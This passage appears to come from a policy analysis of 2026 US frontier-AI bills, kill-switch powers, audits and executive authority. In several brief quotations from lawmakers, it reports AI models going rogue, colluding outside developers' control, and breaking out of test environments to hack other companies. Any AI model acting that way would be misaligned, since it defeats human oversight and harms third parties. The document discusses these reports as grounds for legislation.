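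A hacking incident may also have influenced the bill. On the day the bill was introduced, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked another bill to an "unprecedented" incident involving a rogue OpenAI model. Such an incident is a good reason to want a power to stop models, but not to make that power temporary, give developers a hearing and forbid other agencies to act by another route. Those limits fit the June directive much better. This evidence is circumstantial, since Congress often gives companies such protections when it creates a regulator, but it is the strongest sign that Trump's administration influenced what members wrote.

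### The kill-switch bills and a September without a vote

Lieu introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explained that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in some emergencies.

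The two bills would have been awkward to combine. The FRONTIER Act gave emergency powers to Commerce and barred other federal officials from restricting models on the same grounds, while Lieu and Moran's bill gave similar powers to Homeland Security. Members who supported a power to stop models still had to agree on which department should hold it.

By September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders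 to hold a vote on their bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of this to advance. Saxena found that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer without reaching the floor, so committees were not the main obstacle there. The people who control floor time had several reasons not to schedule votes. Scalise disliked the predecessor of the most developed House bill, Democrats were still writing a framework, and a Senate bill would need 60 votes, but senators were divided among at least three texts. Members also had little time left before an election.

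Trump's actions may have made it easier for congressional leaders to wait. The June review was already in place, and that month Trump was arguing that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. But Congress had many ordinary reasons for delay, and the White House had been skeptical of strict rules before it had its own program for reviewing new models. Good evidence that executive action took the place of legislation would be a Senate leader dropping a planned vote because the administration was handling the problem.

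### An accord, a task force and a deadline for auditors

The voluntary accord of September 29 could have reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, though it came too late to explain why Congress was stuck in the middle of that month. The companies promised independent audits, which were also central to the FRONTIER Act, so a senator who wanted the bill mainly for its audits had less reason to fight for it.

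The Super Intelligence Force set a deadline for that promise, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire their auditors. The July FRONTIER Act would have taken much longer. Commerce would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, which the bill called independent verification organizations. The largest existing developers would have had up to a year after the first suitable organization got its license. If Trump had signed the bill in late January 2027 and Commerce had licensed an auditor as soon as the rules were due, those companies could have waited until late July 2028.

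But the bill would have given auditors much more power. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require the largest developers to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the auditors would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. A developer that refused to hire an auditor could owe up to $1 million a day, whereas the accord is not legally binding.

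If the December deadline produces working audits, the next Congress could codify them, as Congress did with NIST's cybersecurity framework. The June draft contained an audit system almost four months before the accord, and Illinois legislators had also passed an audit requirement. The president may therefore have taken the idea from legislators and carried it out in a weaker form, so it would be misleading to describe codification as Congress adopting a presidential idea.

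Companies also tried to influence the eventual statute. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, and critics judged it against the FRONTIER Act. The draft fits the argument that the June directive made developers want clear rules from Congress. But Anthropic had called for regulation before the directive, and companies that expect a law have an incentive to help write it.

### Three bills after the elections

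In November, Democrats won control of the next Congress. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to another release carried by the same service.

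All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in how much they would control before anything goes wrong. The comparison below draws on Hashim and colleagues' account.

| | Approval before release | Who evaluates models | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive practice in December 2026 | Not required by law, but the government has used export controls to withdraw models | Government testers, with outside auditors due by December 31 | Remain in force |
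| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not required; the government could block a dangerous model | Independent organizations | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act | Required for advanced models | Independent organizations | Remain in force |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence; the secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Remain in force |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to codifying what the administration already does, but the two differ greatly in practice. A statute would require every company it covered to get approval, whereas officials now choose when to intervene and do not admit that developers need permission.

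The revised FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, even if a company planned to use them only internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could use the Act to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues say would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

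None of that codifies Trump's program. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, and its review ends before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would instead build on CAISI, an executive-branch testing center that depends on voluntary agreements, by turning it into a body that could tell companies how to develop AI.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act set out the fullest procedure for judicial review, with a hearing, time limits and a named court. The SAFE sponsors promised strong oversight and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted", for use when a model poses a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary could use it to halt models almost immediately after the law passed, but most other measures would take 18 months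 to begin. This gap could cause trouble, because officials would have a clear power to stop a model before there were safety standards to help developers predict when they might use it.

All three bills leave out the preemption that Trump wanted. Obernolte, who had wanted it from the start, is not a formal sponsor of Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act because the bill dropped it, although the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor even without preemption, and Maloy said she liked that it "leaves room for Utah and other states".

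These proposals are opening offers for the next Congress more than serious attempts to pass a law in this one. Schiff introduced his bill about a month before it would lapse, and Beyer said the SAFE sponsors were still asking experts for advice on their text. The proposals' supporters will have the majority in January, but will still need Republican senators to end a filibuster and either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto.

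### What executive action can take credit for

When members explained why they were legislating, they mostly talked about AI itself. Trahan said Mythos led her to support a federal bill. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), cited expert warnings and "rogue collusive AI agents" that developers could not control. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act was a direct response to a July statement on pacing AI development signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies.

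Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention the June order, the directive or the accord in their statements on the SAFE AI Act. Those actions may still have influenced them. Maloy had a political reason not to present the bill as a rebuke to a Republican president, and an AI system hacking a company is a simpler argument for legislation than the definition of an export. But the sponsors' explanation is plausible, because the same incidents would have given them reason to act even if the White House had done nothing.

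Seven weeks after the companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". If she had the accord in mind, it had given her something to argue against instead of satisfying her. She is unlikely to be typical, though, because members who already wanted strict rules would find a voluntary accord inadequate, while those with doubts about regulation might find it sufficient.

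The elections probably influenced the autumn bills more than the accord did. The Democrats' victory made Republican support less valuable to Trahan in the House, although she would still need it in the Senate.

The bills also took little from the June order. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, rather than using the order's category of "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of hacking ability. Biden's 2023 order had used the same general threshold, and California later adopted it. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but the threshold reappeared in a federal bill 18 months later, probably by way of state law.

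The testing center has had more influence on the bills than any order. Members of both parties have tried to put it into law or give it new powers. These efforts are ordinary codification and began well before the June directive. The directive showed that officials could take a model off the market without clear criteria or a hearing. Bullock thought this made federal legislation urgent, and the July bill's sponsors appear to have noticed the same problem, since their bill limits emergency orders.

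To show that executive action moved Congress closer to passing a law, one would need to find someone who could block a bill and who changed position because of that action. The most likely candidates are Scalise, Trump, and the Republican senators needed to end a filibuster. Trump has given no sign that he would sign a binding statute. Scalise's objections to the June draft matter less now, but only because voters gave the Democrats control of the House schedule.

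## Which executive powers could press the next Congress

Donald Trump will face a Democratic Congress from January 2027, but he will keep almost every power he used on AI developers in 2026. The possible exception is the Defense Production Act, most of which expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### A power that depends on Congress

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains what the Defense Production Act allows. Title I lets a president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for production needed for national defense. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry. The act also contains the information-gathering power that Joe Biden used on AI developers.

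None of these powers clearly lets a president stop the release of a model. Title I of the Defense Production Act mainly lets a president make companies supply things, and Pete Hegseth threatened to use it that way against Anthropic. To control who else gets a product, a president must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". That would be hard to argue about a model, because a developer can offer the same model to as many customers as its chips can serve. The chips are scarcer, so a president could more easily claim priority for government work in data centers.

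The December deadline comes from a stopgap spending law that extended the Defense Production Act by ten weeks. The law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law firm Haynes Boone says that if the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under some existing ones. The act's information-gathering power would also lapse. Its section on voluntary agreements never expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

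We expect Congress to renew the Defense Production Act, though perhaps after a gap. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one of about ten months in 1990–91 and one in the fall of 2025. If the current Congress passes only another short extension, Democrats will write the next renewal. The Defense Department has also requested about $30.4 billion for the act in fiscal 2027, compared with at least $13.1 billion that Congress has provided since fiscal 2020. Because Trump needs Congress for both the renewal and the money, Congress may have more leverage over him on this power than he has over Congress.

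A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until September 2031 but restrict the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could meet the first condition by declaring a national emergency.

### Six powers compared

The speeds below are rough estimates based mostly on how officials have used these powers since 2023. The last column is a forecast of what Trump might want in return for accepting limits on each power.

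| Power | What it reaches | Speed | Who could challenge it | Cost of keeping it in force | Possible trade in a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Supply to the government, subsidies and reports from developers | Days for a priority order, months for reporting | Companies that receive an order | Renewal and money from Congress | A long renewal with funding |
| Export licensing | Foreign access to closed models, which can mean everyone's access | Hours | Developers and perhaps customers, on limited grounds | Lost foreign sales and trust | Clear authority over foreigners' remote use |
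| Procurement and supply-chain exclusion | Companies that sell to the government or its contractors | Days to exclude a supplier, months for new contract terms | The excluded supplier | Loss of the supplier's product | Firm authority to set terms of use in contracts |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign companies and people | Days for a ban, months for a detailed program | Foreign companies, their US users and investors | Yearly renewal of the emergency | A permanent program, as with outbound investment |
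| Grant conditions | States and other grant recipients | Months | States | Anger from senators whose states lose money | Preemption |
| Voluntary agreements backed by a threat | Developers that fear the threat | Days to weeks | Almost nobody | A threat that companies still believe | A legal basis for the audits he has already arranged |

Export licensing is the fastest of these powers and puts the most pressure on the leading developers. It presses Congress indirectly, by giving those companies a reason to ask Republicans for a law with clear criteria. In June, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article against formal licensing in the newsletter Out of Control, suggested that the directive might help Anthropic, which could offer a licensing law as the reasonable replacement once the controls ended. Trump has little reason to use the power this way on purpose, since he doesn't want such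 a law.

The president loses less by excluding a supplier when a rival can replace it. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The exclusion puts little pressure on members of Congress, except those who object to how the Pentagon treats its suppliers.

Emergency economic powers are a poor way to control what an American company releases at home. A president could use them to stop Chinese companies from buying access to American models, though the exemption for informational materials might protect the models' answers. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Biden used these powers for his outbound investment program, which Congress later made permanent, so they have a better record of codification than the other powers in this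 section.

Grant conditions are the only power in the table that mainly puts pressure on state governments, and through them on their senators. Congress can easily counter them. In the stopgap law, it also blocked a proposed rewrite of the general rules for federal grants until December 11. The rewrite wasn't about AI, but Democrats could add a similar clause to a spending bill if Trump again tried to withhold money over state AI laws.

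Voluntary agreements are the executive power most likely to reduce demand for a law, though they may still leave something for Congress to codify. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned after the June order that voluntary programs tend to turn into standards that companies feel obliged to meet, especially once their competitors join. WilmerHale, another law firm, now advises companies to check that any commitments they make match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents, so agreements the White House kept private may become public.

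### What a deal would need

In November, WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 Democratic representatives, with a few races still undecided. If every Democrat supported a bill, they would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. If Trump signed the bill, Democrats would therefore need seven fewer Republican senators and 34 fewer Republican representatives than if he vetoed it.

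Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Giella thinks he might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

Democrats may not be united either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise and members who wanted sweeping regulation. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for new bills on data centers and AI systems. Those bills could compete for time with a bill on frontier models.

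The two sides are far apart in principle on release approval. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval for advanced models, while Trump's June order disclaims any such requirement. A temporary power to stop a dangerous model would be easier to agree on, because Trump has already claimed something like it under export law. A statute would give that power a firmer legal basis.

Accepting judicial review would be a bigger concession for Trump. The Center for American Progress wants review to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the export-control gap in the July FRONTIER Act but also let judges examine security decisions that they now mostly leave alone. Courts would probably protect developers better than the congressional override that the think tank also suggested, because Trump could veto an ordinary resolution.

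Republican senators have more reason than Trump to accept judicial review. He cannot run again, and in January 2029 his successor will inherit the same power to shut a model down by letter. Republicans who expect a Democrat to succeed him should want limits on that power in place before then.

Agency funding looks like the easiest part. The June House draft included $100 million a year for the testing center, about 0.3 percent of what the Defense Department wants for the Defense Production Act. Trump's March framework opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, so he would probably accept money for testing more readily than power to regulate. Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the work a priority, but thinks a statute would still be useful to a later official, or to Lutnick after a serious incident.

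Trump has asked for preemption more clearly than for anything else, and Democrats have just dropped it from their bills. The obvious compromise is the narrow version that Bullock thought most safety advocates could accept, in which federal rules replace state laws only on the same subjects. State laws could remain in force until the federal rules are ready. This would give Trump much less than he wanted in 2025, but more than Congress has given him so far.

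Disagreement over liability could prevent a deal. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for harm their models unintentionally cause to others, and companies would presumably fight that harder than they would fight audits. A narrower bargain, modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity law, would give companies immunity for sharing information about incidents but leave them liable for the incidents themselves.

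A whistleblower provision might win a Republican vote while giving up little. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has a bill to protect AI company employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken the law. Bullock considers Grassley's bill the best model available, and notes that the June House draft protected only people who reported violations.

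If Trump signs a frontier AI law in 2027, it will probably combine a temporary stop power, some court review, money for the testing center and narrow preemption, without general release approval. It would have the best chance as part of a defense or spending bill. But the year will more likely end without a law, because Trump already has most of what this bargain would give him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, forecasts that the elections could bring a federal standard but not end the differences among state laws.

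### Why either side might wait

Trump loses little by vetoing a bill as long as nothing goes badly wrong. He keeps his discretion, and the companies keep their voluntary program. But after a serious incident, voters could blame him for blocking the law, and Republicans who voted to sustain the veto would share the blame.

Democrats might welcome a veto as an issue for 2028. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that 81 percent of voters in his group's poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. The poll is weak evidence of how people would vote, because an advocacy group ran it and "AI safety" is easy to agree with, but a politician could reasonably see an advantage in the issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028.

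A hypothetical example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose Democrats value a strong federal law at 100, a compromise at 50 (after accounting for any state laws it would override), and the existing state laws alone at 20. Suppose too that half of what they care about happens before January 2029.

If they take the compromise and it stays in force unchanged, they get 50. If they wait, they get 20 until 2029, and after that 100 if they can pass the strong law or 20 if they can't. With an even chance of passing it, waiting is worth an average of 40. They should accept this compromise but refuse one worth 35.

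An even chance is optimistic, because Democrats would have to win the presidency, keep both chambers, and either find 60 votes in the Senate or change the filibuster. If the chance is one in four, waiting is worth only 30, so even the compromise, at 35, is better. Faster progress in AI also makes waiting less attractive, since more of the important developments would happen before 2029.

The example assumes that a weak law would prevent a stronger one. If Congress could easily strengthen the law later, Democrats would have even less reason to hold out. They worry that companies would use a weak law to argue that Congress had already done enough, so an expiry date on preemption might be worth more to them than a slightly stricter audit.

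### Act first, legislate first, or leave it to the president

The case for acting now and codifying later is that it gives the government more time to prepare. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the expertise to regulate AI in days or months, and may need it within two years. He is arguing for a statute, but the same reasoning favors starting with whatever powers a president already has. Testers can learn from real models while Congress negotiates, and members can then see what works.

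Acting first and legislating later depends on officials who have little reason to give up power. Executive action also builds expertise only if the people stay, and the testing center kept changing leaders in 2026. Someone who favors acting first should therefore ask for a deadline by which the president must send Congress a bill, though the deadline wouldn't make Congress pass it.

People who want Congress to legislate before the president acts worry about favoritism. The Center for American Progress says a president might favor a company in which his family has invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. These scenarios are hypothetical, but similar discretion has drawn complaints elsewhere. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on subsidies that included money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania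 to New York. Republicans tend to support gas pipelines, so their backing doesn't prove that officials chose the projects as political favors. Grabow (2026) says in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries.

Favoritism under the Defense Production Act is weak evidence for legislating first, because Congress passed that act. A vague statute can give a president as much room for favoritism as an executive order. The FRONTIER Act would still let a commerce secretary decide which risks look imminent, although the secretary would have to give reasons that a judge could review. Refusing to act until Congress agrees would also leave the government with very few ways to respond if a dangerous model appeared in the meantime. The more persuasive case for legislating first allows emergency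 action but requires it to end quickly unless Congress approves a longer program.

Trump comes closest to the third view, that a president should keep the rules and adapt them as the technology changes. The best argument for this view is speed. The June order gave officials 60 days to develop a test and a threshold, and they can revise both without a vote. Congress might take years to change a threshold written into law. A statute based on computing power could miss a dangerous model that needed less computing, while covering harmless ones.

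The Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, argues in *Real Action on Artificial Intelligence* that no executive order can do Congress's job, and that legislators can refine a bill with a flexibility other methods lack. But legislators lose much of that flexibility once the bill becomes law. A better answer is for Congress to write the procedure into law and direct an agency to update the technical thresholds. Courts now want such delegations to be clear, so the bill would have to specify exactly what the agency may change.

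Flexible rules also hurt the companies they are supposed to benefit. Out of Control argues that unexplained use of export controls will make developers delay new models, because they cannot tell what might trigger a shutdown. A president could reduce that uncertainty by publishing criteria, but investors would take limited comfort from criteria the president could change.

### Making an action easier to codify

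Members of Congress can't easily write a program into law if they can't read its rules. Even if the hacking tests stay classified, Trump could publish the rest of the framework, with a time limit for each step and who decides it. Ropes & Gray noted that the June order's classified criteria would not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. Public comment would also show members which companies object, and to what, before they vote.

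An expiry date gives Congress a reason to return to the subject. The Defense Production Act began with seven sets of powers, and Congress kept only three when it first renewed the act in 1953. It dropped the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A frontier AI program could also start with broad powers that Congress narrows at renewal.

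An expiry date in an executive order is much weaker, because the president can unilaterally extend it or let the program lapse. Congress may also miss the date, as it did when Trump set a deadline for replacing the DACA immigration program. The date is more likely to work if it falls when a spending or defense bill is due and both sides would lose something they want if Congress missed it.

The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, in the text published in March, would limit a president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The president could extend this by up to 180 days only after personally reporting to Congress that national defense required it. An order on frontier AI could copy both limits but with much shorter periods, since a year is a long time for a model to stay off the market.

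Reports to Congress are most useful when they contain facts members could use to write a law. A report on model reviews could list how many models officials examined, how long each review took, how many releases officials delayed, and whether developers fixed the problems they found. A classified annex could hold the details. The president should also name an official to testify about the results. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to hold hearings on the testing center anyway, so having a record ready would save time.

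A program with public rules and regular reports would probably be more likely to become law than the present one, but mostly as a voluntary program.
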